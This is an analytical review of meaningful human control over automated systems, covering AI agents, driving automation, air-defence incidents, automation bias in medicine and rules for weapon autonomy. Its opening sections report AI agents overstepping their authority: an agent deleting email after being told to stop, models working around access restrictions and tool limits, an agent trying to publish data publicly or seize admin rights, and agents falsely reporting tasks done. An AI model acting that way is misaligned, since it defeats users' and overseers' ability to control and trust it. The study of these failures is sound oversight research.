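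It can be hard to tell whether a person has meaningful control of an agent, as a 2026 case shows. In February, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to a real email account. Yue told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until told to. *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that the same procedure had worked for weeks on a test inbox. The real inbox was much bigger, and the instruction to wait seems to have been lost when the software compressed the mail to fit the model's working memory. The agent started deleting emails and kept going after Yue ordered it to stop. Yue couldn't halt it from the phone and had to run to the computer.

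Yue's specification was clear. If the agent lost the rule, this looks like a translation failure. But when Yue asked, the agent replied that it remembered the rule and had violated it, which would make this a compliance failure. A language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, so the reply doesn't settle which failure occurred. The agent had behaved well on the test inbox for weeks, but that gave no more assurance than the husky classifier's perfect score, because the size of the inbox turned out to matter and nobody had varied it.

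### When instructions don't bind

The proposal assumes that an agent's behaviour will change when its agenda does. Researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University tested something close to this in October 2026. According to SmarterArticles, agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2 per cent of cases, over thousands of test runs. The rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower, depending on how closely the tests resemble what people ask agents to do, but 19.2 per cent is too high for anyone to assume that a written limit will hold.

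The same month, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases on real websites, some of them run by US federal, state and local agencies. Claude models had worked around data access restrictions, exploited a basic software flaw, bypassed limits in their own web tool, and submitted a sensitive form when they should not have. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that one model told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than security incidents it had disclosed earlier in the year. IANS adds that Anthropic nevertheless restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

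A list of incidents can't show how often agents do this, but several of the restrictions were technical, so replacing written instructions with technical barriers isn't a complete solution. A barrier may stop an agent that makes a random mistake but fail against one that keeps looking for another way to finish the task.

Some barriers do work. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can write files and run commands on a user's computer. In its "auto mode", a separate program checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three actions that this check blocked inside the company. After a report failed to upload to an internal drive, the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another time, it tried to shut down a large number of running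 jobs. In the third case, it responded to a request for read-only access to billing by trying to get full administrative control. Each time, the agent then found a safer way or asked the user.

Inspection may also fail if the agent's reports are wrong. Baum and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues, who attacked working agents to find weaknesses and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. In some cases the agents reported completing a task when the state of the system showed they had not. A group leader who reads only the secretary's weekly summary would miss this, so some of the records have to come from a source other than the agent.

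### How people supervise agents now

Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93 per cent of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97 per cent according to figures Anthropic gave in August. The company suspects that many people click "approve" by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97 requests in 100 if 97 of them were harmless.

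An experiment gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the study replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would run. Anthropic reports that the testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers refused only 6 commands that the check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

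The testers were not protecting their own projects, and people may look harder when a mistake would destroy their own work. Anthropic was also defending a change to its product. But the gap is so large that these caveats probably don't reverse it. The people in the experiment were in the loop for every command and added almost no safety beyond what the check provided.

Users pay more attention to plans than to requests for individual permissions. They reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of the permission requests. A rejected plan was not necessarily dangerous, since the user may have wanted something else. But the difference is encouraging for anticipatory oversight, because it suggests that people use their judgement when they can see a whole course of action before the agent begins.

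However, people may follow an agent's lead on larger questions too. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned the agent to favour one option, and the analysts chose that option 86 per cent of the time. Some of this agreement could be chance, but because the assignment was random, such a high figure is hard to explain without the agent's influence. Someone who lets an agent help draft its own agenda could end up offloading, in Wood's sense, the choice of limits.

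Many users don't approve individual steps at all. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin in a mode that bypasses permission checks. In an earlier study by the company, new users let the agent proceed without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder. The share was above 40 per cent for users with at least 750 sessions, according to jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki that summarises the study. Over the same range of experience, the rate at which users interrupted the agent rose from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent.

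One interpretation is that experienced users move from being in the loop to being on it. The Decoder, however, concludes that these users don't intervene much more often. The increase in interruptions may also reflect harder tasks, on which the agent needs more correction. The move away from approvals may not be due to trust alone. According to the study's text, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the default settings required approval for every action, so some users may have been adjusting the product to their preferences.

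None of these figures measures whether users understood what the agent was doing or could have reversed it. Users may let a session run uninterrupted because they watched closely and were satisfied, or because they were not watching.

In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. An agenda should contain this kind of condition for calling a human, but here Anthropic wrote it. Some of the control that users had over individual commands has therefore moved to the company's designers, although users and their organisations can add actions that the check must always refuse. The experiment suggests that most users lose little protection, but they now depend on rules that few of them will have read. Anthropic still recommends that people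 review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Paperwork and luck

Baum and colleagues recognise that an agenda can create an illusion of control. An organisation might write one, hold monthly inspections and file the records without any of this affecting what the agent does. They admit that their proposal would not prevent the illusion, but argue that it would at least make it detectable. An agenda that gives reasons looks different from a checklist, and reading a week's logs for patterns is different from storing them. They add that the principal would remain answerable even if she treated her oversight as a formality.

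The documents are easier to fake than the reply implies. A language model can write a thoughtful agenda, full of reasons, faster than a person can read it. A more reliable check would be to change an instruction and see whether the agent's behaviour changes with it, which applies the tracking condition to the agenda. An auditor could also ask when an inspection last led to a revision. If a busy agent has run for a year under the same agenda, that suggests nobody has been inspecting it, since few authors could foresee everything the agent would encounter in that time.

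The other objection concerns moral luck, which is when people's moral position depends on things they don't control. Suppose two group leaders write identical agendas with equal care, but only one group faces an unusual emergency that the agenda doesn't cover, and a student there is harmed. Baum and colleagues accept that their scheme redistributes luck instead of removing it. Both leaders are answerable for whatever harm occurs within their roles, and the unlucky one can escape blame by showing that she couldn't reasonably have anticipated the emergency.

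That deals fairly well with blame. But only one of the two will ever have to explain herself to an angry family, and having to justify oneself can be hard even with a perfect excuse. Reviewing agendas regularly, whether or not anything has gone wrong, would make the burden more equal and might reveal the gap before it affected a student.

The scheme also takes time that many principals don't have. Baum and colleagues say that organisations must treat inspection time as a requirement, and that the people affected need a recognised right to complain and the means to use it. A student who doesn't know that software declined the meeting can't contest the decision.

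They judge that current agents don't meet the conditions on holding reasons, keeping readable records and applying revisions in any substantial sense. Their most demanding conclusion is that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight and can't yet have it, people should postpone using them. This follows from their argument, and the evidence on overstepping supports it, though much depends on what counts as high risk. The secretary could start with permission to draft refusals but not send them. But a series of small steps can become serious even if no single step looks risky, so people may classify an agent as low-risk and discover their mistake only at inspection.

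Baum and colleagues' account also covers only one principal at a time. It leaves out agents that negotiate with each other and agents that answer to several people or to an institution. If the group leader's secretary arranges a meeting with a colleague's secretary, each may follow its own agenda correctly and still agree to a time that suits neither the group leader nor the colleague.

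## What studies and incidents show about human supervisors

The user of an AI agent, the driver of a partly automated car and the crew of a missile battery all keep some of the work, usually noticing and stopping mistakes. This gives them control only if they can do it. A supervisor needs enough time, correct information about the situation, and an understanding of how the machine works and where it fails. They also need the skill to judge the task themselves, the authority to overrule the machine, and the willingness to do so. One missing condition can make the others useless. A doctor with an hour to spare and the authority to change a diagnosis will still let a mistake through if they can't read the scan.

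### Drivers who felt in control

What supervisors say about feeling in control may not match what they do. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a driving simulator. The 24 volunteers, aged 23 to 36, came from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology. Each wore a virtual reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. The simulated car kept to 50 km/h, and the drivers had no pedals. To overtake slower traffic, they had to move into the oncoming lane. At some point in every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect them. The drivers knew that the system might fail and that they would then have to intervene.

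The experiment used two kinds of automation. Under haptic shared control, the driver and the car steer at the same time, and the driver feels the car's steering as a force in the wheel. Under traded control, only one of them steers at a time. The car gives way when the driver pushes hard enough on the wheel, and gradually takes over again about a second after the driver stops. Each person drove once by hand and then four times with each kind of automation.

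George and colleagues had predicted eight differences in behaviour, and four of them appeared:

| Measure | Traded control, compared with shared control |
|---|---|
| Time to react to the failure | 1.33 standard deviations longer |
| Shortest time to a collision with the motorcyclist | 0.35 standard deviations shorter |
| Greatest force the driver used on the wheel | 0.57 standard deviations higher |
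| Number of times the driver took over | 1.37 standard deviations lower |

The gap in reaction times is large, but some of it may be a measurement artefact, because the researchers identified the driver's first response differently for each kind of automation.

After each automated drive, the drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10. They gave shared control higher scores for having enough control, understanding the car, working with it, safety and trust. They also reacted faster under shared control.

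But once George and colleagues allowed for the kind of automation, drivers felt more in control on drives where they reacted more slowly, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. This may be because a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which may feel more like taking control. The result could also be due to chance. The researchers tested 15 predicted links between feelings and behaviour, and if none were real, there would still be about a one in five chance of at least one result this strong. The experiment gives no reason to think that drivers who feel in control are reacting quickly.

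Only one of the 15 links came out as predicted. Drivers felt the car understood them less when they and the car pulled the wheel in opposite directions. But the car was following a pre-recorded path and couldn't understand them. A manufacturer could perhaps make drivers feel that a car was tracking their reasons just by softening its steering.

The drivers also rated themselves as highly responsible under both kinds of automation. George and colleagues suggest that telling people they are responsible is enough to make them feel responsible, even when the system's limitations make the job hard. They treat their results as preliminary because there were so few drivers, all from similar backgrounds.

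In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) analysed interviews with 99 people who used a test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software on real roads. They searched for remarks about safety and trust, and judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted. In 50 of the remarks about safety, the car had not done what the driver wanted, but in 13 of those 50 the driver still felt safe.

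Some drivers had a good reason for their confidence. One felt safe because they kept a foot near the accelerator and could override sudden braking. Another had partly stopped judging the car, and when it used its turn signal differently from human drivers, took this as a sign that it drove better than they did. The interviews can't show whether either driver was right, because nobody measured how they drove. The later experiment did measure driving, but only in a simulator.

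### Four minutes in the Strait of Hormuz

Air defence crews have supervised automated weapons for decades. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied several cases in which crews shot down the wrong aircraft.

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airport that both airliners and military aircraft used. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks ships and aircraft and controls the cruiser's weapons. The airliner appeared on the radar at 10:47. By 10:51 the captain had decided to fire, and all 290 people on the airliner died.

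The crew took the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and told the captain it was descending, although Aegis showed it climbing. The mistake about its descent seems to have come from a change in the aircraft's number. Aegis had first numbered it 4474, then automatically switched it to 4131, the number another American ship, the USS Sides, was using for it. Aegis gave 4474 to a US Navy plane landing on an aircraft carrier. The captain didn't know about the switch, and anyone who looked up the old number would presumably have found a plane that really was descending. The officer in charge of tactics against aircraft could have caught the mistake by checking the display, but didn't.

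The crew also radioed warnings and took the silence as a sign of hostility. The airliner's pilot was probably not listening on the channels they used.

Lack of time doesn't fully explain the decision. The Sides had the same radar data, and its captain held fire because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a fighter. But the Vincennes crew were fighting a gun battle and using Aegis in combat for the first time. A year earlier, Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on an American frigate whose captain had chosen not to fire at the approaching jet. The US had since given its captains more freedom to shoot.

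Accounts of Aegis's role differ. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment* that Aegis had identified the plane as a civilian airliner, and they use the case as an example of people wrongly distrusting a computer. Bode and Watts, citing the Pentagon's investigation, write that Aegis couldn't determine aircraft types and left that to human judgement. They write that the crew had the correct altitude in front of them, but in a form that was easy to misread under stress.

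In January 2020, an Iranian crew near Tehran had far less time, about ten seconds, to interpret the radar data on a Ukrainian airliner. Their superiors had warned them to expect cruise missiles. By the Iranian military's account, the operator tried to get authorisation to fire but couldn't get through, and fired anyway. The crash killed 176 people. The crew's duty to ask a superior didn't protect the passengers, because the operator couldn't reach anyone who might have refused.

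### How the Patriot's crews lost their role

The crews of the Patriot, an American air defence missile system, lost control more gradually. In automatic mode, a Patriot battery can fire without further human action once an operator sets it to "ready", and the crew have only a few seconds to veto a launch. According to official figures, the Patriot destroyed 79 per cent of the Scud missiles that Iraq fired at Saudi Arabia in the 1991 Gulf War, although a congressional report later put its overall success rate against Scuds below 9 per cent. The US Army became so confident in the automatic mode that it reduced the crews' training and used less experienced people.

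In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The crew sent an electronic signal to check whether it was friendly and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they shot the jet down. The officer who made the decision was 22 and fresh out of training. In early April, Patriots also shot down an American F-18. The two incidents killed three aircrew and made up 2 of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign.

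The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire, but did not understand the system well enough to see a reason to. The Army knew that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, and exercises had shown that its friend-or-foe check worked poorly. Bode and Watts report that the Army treated misclassification as a software problem it would soon fix, instead of making sure that crews knew about it. British investigators found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

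Since 1987, US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before such a system uses lethal force. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the Patriot for the US Army, says that in practice this can mean little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

Nobody planned to make the crews irrelevant, but each software update automated a little more of their work, until their job became what Bode and Watts describe as minimal but impossibly complex. Bode and Watts argue that armed forces have come to accept this as normal. Because they chose cases that ended in disaster, their study can't show how often crews supervise such weapons successfully. But the Patriot's failures had ordinary causes that could easily recur elsewhere, such as a known fault that nobody explained to the people who needed to watch for it.

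### Agreeing too readily

Even a supervisor who has time and authority may not use them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, or to overlook a problem because the machine hasn't flagged it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, calls an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of the bias's size. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

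Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when an AI suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did much better with wrong suggestions, but still rated only 46 per cent of those mammograms correctly, compared with 82 per cent when the suggestion was right. The suggestions were simulated, so doctors might respond differently to a product they know well.

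Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found a less dramatic effect in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases they replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one after the AI gave wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make this happen more often, but it made the errors larger.

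Researchers can measure how far people move towards advice by a ratio called the weight of advice:

(*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

Here *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate. A pathologist who first estimates 40 per cent, sees the AI's estimate of 60 and settles on 50 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. In a related statistical analysis, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the pathologist's own first estimate did, and more so under time pressure.

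It is sensible to move halfway towards an adviser's answer if the adviser is independent and about as good as you are. The problem for a supervisor is moving as far towards a wrong answer as towards a right one.

The rate of automation bias can also be low when a supervisor misses most of a machine's errors. Suppose a doctor reviews 1,000 scans with a program that gets 50 of them wrong, and notices 10 of the mistakes. The doctor has accepted wrong advice on the other 40, which is only 4 per cent of the scans but 80 per cent of the program's errors.

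People often do better with a machine's help even though they are bad at catching its mistakes. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, correct AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8, with a drop of 9.6 points among students. Clinicians in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reached the right diagnosis 62.5 per cent of the time when the software's suggestion was correct and 40 per cent when it was not. A hospital might reasonably adopt a program with results like these, but it shouldn't assume that having a doctor sign off each result will remove most of the errors.

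### Skills that fade

If experience protects people from bad advice, it matters whether they keep their skills once a machine does more of the work. Much of the recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can highlight possible growths during the examination. Finding more adenomas reduces patients' later risk of bowel cancer and death, according to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*.

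*Augmentation or erosion* discusses a study of how often doctors found adenomas in colonoscopies done without AI. The rate fell from 28.4 per cent before the doctors began using AI routinely to 22.4 per cent afterwards, a drop of about a fifth within months. Because the study was observational, other changes, such as a different mix of patients, could explain some of the drop. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence inconsistent, because a prospective trial found that doctors' skills neither improved nor declined.

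In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) build a general theory of "autonomy surrender" on findings of this kind. They distinguish a person's readiness to think for themselves from the underlying skill. Readiness can drop during a session, and a lighter load can help restore it, whereas skill fades over weeks to years without practice. They predict that beyond some threshold people will find it hard to take back control, and may eventually prefer not to. They offer no new data and call the existing evidence "convergent rather than conclusive".

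One part of the theory is useful even if there is no such threshold. People relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it, but a pilot who must take over in seconds has no time to relearn it. Margondai and colleagues therefore object to accounts of meaningful human control that assume people can always take over. If they are right, a system could pass every check on the day it enters service and fail the same checks two years later because its operators have stopped practising, even if the machine has not changed.

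### Moral judgement as a skill

Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, argues that people can lose moral judgement in a similar way. Starting from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, Schwarz holds that moral agents must see themselves as responsible, know enough to foresee what may happen, and decide by a process that is their own.

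According to Schwarz, AI-supported weapons undermine these conditions even when a person makes the final choice. Operators tend to think quickly and automatically, which reduces doubt, and to treat the computer as the expert. They often can't tell what a recommendation is based on. The system also works so quickly that they have little time to consider whether a killing is justified.

An operator who gets a questionable order from a commander may know the commander's background and prejudices, and can challenge the order on those grounds. The same operator knows much less about software that recommends a target. If the software makes more mistakes about people with darker skin, the operator may see no sign of it on the screen.

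Schwarz also warns that people who stop making hard moral decisions may lose the ability to make them, a "de-skilling of moral faculties". This warning is much more speculative than the claim that operators lack time and understanding, which the air defence cases support. Schwarz offers no measurements of moral decline. Loss of medical skill is a weak analogy, since the evidence for it is mixed and recognising a growth is a different kind of ability from making a moral decision. Schwarz also mentions post-traumatic stress among drone operators, which suggests that some people who kill through a screen still find it morally troubling. Researchers could test for the decline by giving operators the same moral problems before and after a long posting.

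The argument about speed applies less to people who set a weapon's limits well before launch, as Wood recommends, but they may still not understand how the weapon selects targets.

### What helps

Some evidence suggests that training makes people better supervisors. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 US Army cadets at West Point to identify pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of their wings and tail. After most answers, the cadets received advice that they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Some of the advice was wrong. When the advice was attributed to an AI and could be checked against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for a group of 702 young people from nine countries with some university education.

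The cadets also considered how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when they read that it had been tested extensively, and in 4.6 per cent when they read that testing was still under way. People in the comparison group changed their answers almost equally often in both cases.

Kahn and colleagues think that military education probably contributed, but say they can't prove it. The comparison group took part in 2022, three years before the cadets. More importantly, the cadets got 77 per cent of the practice questions right, while the comparison group got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have little reason to reject anyone's advice. The result may therefore owe more to skill at the task than to learning about AI.

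Better design can make mistakes easier to notice and correct. After the Vincennes disaster, a seven-year research project led to changes in the Aegis displays that removed obvious sources of error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels they believed an AI had suggested. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort, so people will probably approve too many mistakes if they can approve with one click but have to fill in a form to disagree.

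Explanations are a less reliable remedy. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, showing people the reasons for a program's answer doesn't consistently reduce automation bias, and sometimes increases their trust in wrong answers. Kahn and colleagues cite research supporting designs that make people check an answer independently. Checking takes time, so these designs suit pathologists better than missile crews.

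Giving each supervisor fewer systems to watch should help if they are overloaded, but it could make matters worse if they already have too little to do and their attention drifts. According to a US Army review, this loss of vigilance was a key factor in the Patriot shootings. Another approach is to give the supervisor a continuous part in the task, as shared steering did in the simulator experiment.

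After the 2003 shootings, the US military also required Patriot crews to get specific permission from the air force's controlling authority before firing. This added a second decision-maker, but ballistic missiles arrive so quickly that, in Hawley's words, the requirement "took Patriot out of the fight".

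## How low the required level of control can go

Patriot crews had to ask permission before firing. This rule protected friendly pilots but weakened missile defence. Whether it was too much control depends on what the control was for. If its purpose was to save lives, the military could weigh the pilots against the people a missile might kill. If its purpose was to ensure that a person makes every decision to kill, the rule might be worth keeping even if more people died.

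### What human control is for

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini give human control three functions. It should catch a weapon's failures, keep someone accountable for what the weapon does, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives.

Even a weapon that makes fewer mistakes overall than a soldier needs someone to catch its failures. Amoroso, a professor of international law, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, point out that machines and people make different kinds of mistakes. In tests designed to fool them, image-recognition systems have taken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A person might easily catch some of the weapon's mistakes.

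Accountability here means criminal responsibility, and convicting someone of a war crime requires proof of intent or knowledge. If a weapon attacks a hospital because of a bizarre recognition error, the commander can say nobody could have foreseen it, and the engineers can say they couldn't test the weapon in every possible battle. Amoroso and Tamburrini want people to have enough control over the choice of targets for a court to convict someone justly.

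Control alone may not ensure that someone can be held criminally responsible. The legal scholar Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, imagines a trained and well-informed operator who launches a well-tested weapon, which then seriously violates the law of war. It is clear who was in control, but nobody acted wilfully, so nobody is guilty of a crime. Crootof would prefer an international system of liability that compensates the victims. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply to proposals of this kind that payment by a state can't replace the punishment of individuals, because only criminal law condemns the act as a wrong against the international community. They may be right, but Crootof's operator would still not be guilty, having not acted wilfully.

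The demand for a moral agent is based on human dignity. Better engineering could reduce failures and make them easier to foresee, but it would not turn a weapon into a moral agent.

In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, Jovana Davidovic (2025) argues that people can control AI-enabled weapons in various ways and that policy needs a careful taxonomy of these forms of control. Davidovic also distinguishes five purposes of human control, in civilian life as well as in war: safety, responsibility, dignity, democratic engagement or consent, and the stability of institutions.

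Suppose a parole board uses software to predict which prisoners will reoffend. For safety, researchers should test whether the board's corrections improve the predictions, and if they don't, the board should stop making corrections. Responsibility requires that someone clearly answer for each result, though who that is may matter less. Dignity may require a person to make the final decision even if the software is more accurate. For consent or fair procedure, the prisoner needs an explanation of the score and a way to challenge it, which no amount of supervision by the board can provide.

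An institution that only wants to keep the public's trust may need no more than the appearance of control, such as a board member who attends every hearing and never changes a result. Article 36 objected to this kind of nominal control in 2013.

### Five levels of weapon control

Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapts research on human supervision of machines to define five levels of human control over weapons. Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, judges each level by whether it lets people think carefully. Fast, automatic thinking is good enough for riding a bicycle, but it suppresses doubt and ignores missing evidence. An operator who relies on it may see a man firing a rifle and take him for an enemy, when a quick look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf that hunts his goats.

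Amoroso and Tamburrini use the same levels with small changes, but they come to different conclusions:

| Level | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A human considers a target and starts the attack | Ideal | Normal requirement |
| 2. A program suggests several targets and a human chooses | Could be acceptable, if the human deliberates | Normal requirement |
| 3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it | Unacceptable | Allowed by exception, for targets people chose at the planning stage or in places without civilians |
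| 4. A program selects a target and attacks unless a human vetoes it | Unacceptable | Allowed by exception, for defence against objects such as missiles |
| 5. A program selects a target and attacks without further human involvement | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects level 3 because of automation bias. In an experiment with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, Mary Cummings found that people at this level became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. Level 4 adds time pressure. An attack also goes ahead unless the operator stops it, which Sharkey says undermines the law's presumptions in favour of protecting civilians. Even level 2 is risky if the program ranks the targets, because a hurried operator may simply take the one at the top.

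These are good reasons to distrust a quick approval, but the level is only a rough guide to how carefully someone thinks. An officer at level 3 who has an hour and independent photographs to assess a single proposed target could deliberate better than an officer at level 2 who has ten seconds to choose from a list. The guidelines also make no exception for missile defences, where operators can't take an hour to decide and the target is usually an object rather than a person.

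### A strict rule with exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini think no single level of human control suits every weapon. They reject the Dutch government's view that commanders can exercise enough control at the planning stage, because a plan may be out of date by the time the weapon finds a target. They also reject a ban on all autonomy in weapons, which would outlaw missile shields that few people object to.

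They propose a strict default instead. Every weapon would need level 1 or 2 unless states had agreed on an exception for that kind of weapon and use. Each exception would take the form of an if-then rule, which they call a "bridge rule" because it connects general principles to particular weapons. The "if" part describes three things:

- *What* the weapon is for: whether it attacks or defends, whether its targets have people in them, and whether people chose those targets in advance.
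- *Where* it operates, and especially whether civilians may be present.
- *How* it works, including any features that make it less predictable, such as learning, acting in a swarm, or circling in search of a target.

The "then" part sets the level of control. In one of their examples, if a weapon only defends against objects and operates in sufficiently orderly surroundings, then a human must supervise it and be able to override its choices. This is level 4, which would suit Israel's Iron Dome or Germany's MANTIS, which shoot down incoming rockets and shells.

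A low level of control would be harder to justify for the Israeli Harpy NG, which can circle over an area for up to nine hours, looking for enemy radar to destroy. Its targets are objects too, but it attacks instead of defending, and in nine hours the enemy could move a mobile radar next to a school. The long search counts in favour of requiring level 1 or 2.

A robotic sentry in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea is a harder case, because its targets are people. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow level 3 there, since civilians are not supposed to be present. A human would still have to approve each attack and could check whether the person in view was wounded or surrendering.

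The exception for missile shields has become narrower. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, an earlier version of Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal, level 4 could be acceptable for any weapon that defended a site or vehicle with people in it. The later version limits the exception to weapons that defend only against objects. But a system meant to hit only objects can still kill people by mistake, as when a Patriot that was supposed to be shooting at missiles hit a British jet. Amoroso and Tamburrini could answer that airspace full of friendly aircraft isn't orderly enough for the exception, but then the exception depends heavily on the part of the rule about where a weapon is used.

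Level 5 rules out much of what Wood defends. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that limits set in advance can reduce a weapon's autonomy, but not that such limits are usually enough. They make one exception, for cases where the area and time are so small that the operator is really the one choosing the targets. For example, someone who fires a salvo of missiles at a particular line of tanks has chosen those tanks, even if which missile hits which tank is settled automatically.

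By contrast, someone who sends a Brimstone missile to find a target within a designated box has not chosen the target. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case but would not make an exception for it. They note that the first version of Brimstone could work only this way, and that the Royal Air Force found it incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The air force had the missile modified so that a person could pick the target with a laser. This is some evidence against the claim that nobody objects to such weapons, though rules of engagement can be stricter than morality or law requires.

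The strict default matters most for weapons that nobody has thought of yet. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, the ICRC's proposal prohibits certain weapons and permits the rest under conditions. Their own proposal forbids low levels of control until states agree otherwise, so it covers a new weapon even if no treaty mentions it. The drawback is that states might take years to agree to allow a safe and useful weapon.

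### Crootof's floor

Crootof also wants to limit what meaningful human control can mean, but bases the limit on the law of war. That law already requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters, keep civilian harm proportionate and take feasible precautions. Crootof calls these duties an "interpretative floor", meaning that states may interpret meaningful human control in many ways as long as they don't weaken these protections.

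This floor sets a minimum level of protection, not of control. It can even work as an upper limit on control, since Crootof would reject outright any definition that puts control first when doing so increases the risk to soldiers and civilians. In one of Crootof's examples, a commander can attack a target with either a precision-guided weapon or a piloted bomber. The pilot can react to what happens on the way, but the guided weapon may be more accurate, so it needs less explosive force and endangers fewer people. A rule that favoured the pilot for the sake of control could kill more civilians. Crootof also warns that requiring human approval for every action in defence against cyberattacks would be a dangerous obstacle.

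Suppose that a new weapon would kill fewer civilians at level 5 than at level 2. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still forbid its use at level 5, while Crootof would not forbid it for lack of human control. This disagreement becomes serious only when there is good evidence about how the weapon will behave in a real war. Armies seldom have such evidence, so the two sides may disagree less often in practice than this example suggests. Amoroso and Tamburrini defend their strict default partly by citing this uncertainty.

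Crootof's floor doesn't determine how much control people need. A weapon with no human control would not breach it if the weapon complied perfectly with the law. Crootof thinks a requirement of meaningful control could usefully add to the law, and expects states to work out its content through practice. The floor also doesn't settle what to do if waiting for a human decision puts soldiers in more danger and civilians in less.

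### How much review is enough

If control is only a way to prevent mistakes, simple arithmetic shows how little might be enough. The following figures are invented. A company's software pays *N* invoices a month and sends a proportion *e* of the payments to the wrong account. Staff review a randomly chosen share *r* of the payments before the money leaves, and they catch a proportion *c* of the mistakes they see. On average:

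uncaught errors = *N* × *e* × (1 − *r* × *c*)

Suppose that *N* is 10,000, *e* is 0.1 per cent and *c* is 0.9, and that the company can tolerate two wrong payments a month. Without any review there would be ten. The company therefore needs 10 × (1 − 0.9*r*) to be no more than 2, which means reviewing about 89 per cent of payments. The table shows what happens if the software improves, and if the company then gives it more work:

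| | Payments | Error rate | Errors without review | Share to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 89% |
| Better software | 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 | None |
| Better software with more work | 100,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 89% |

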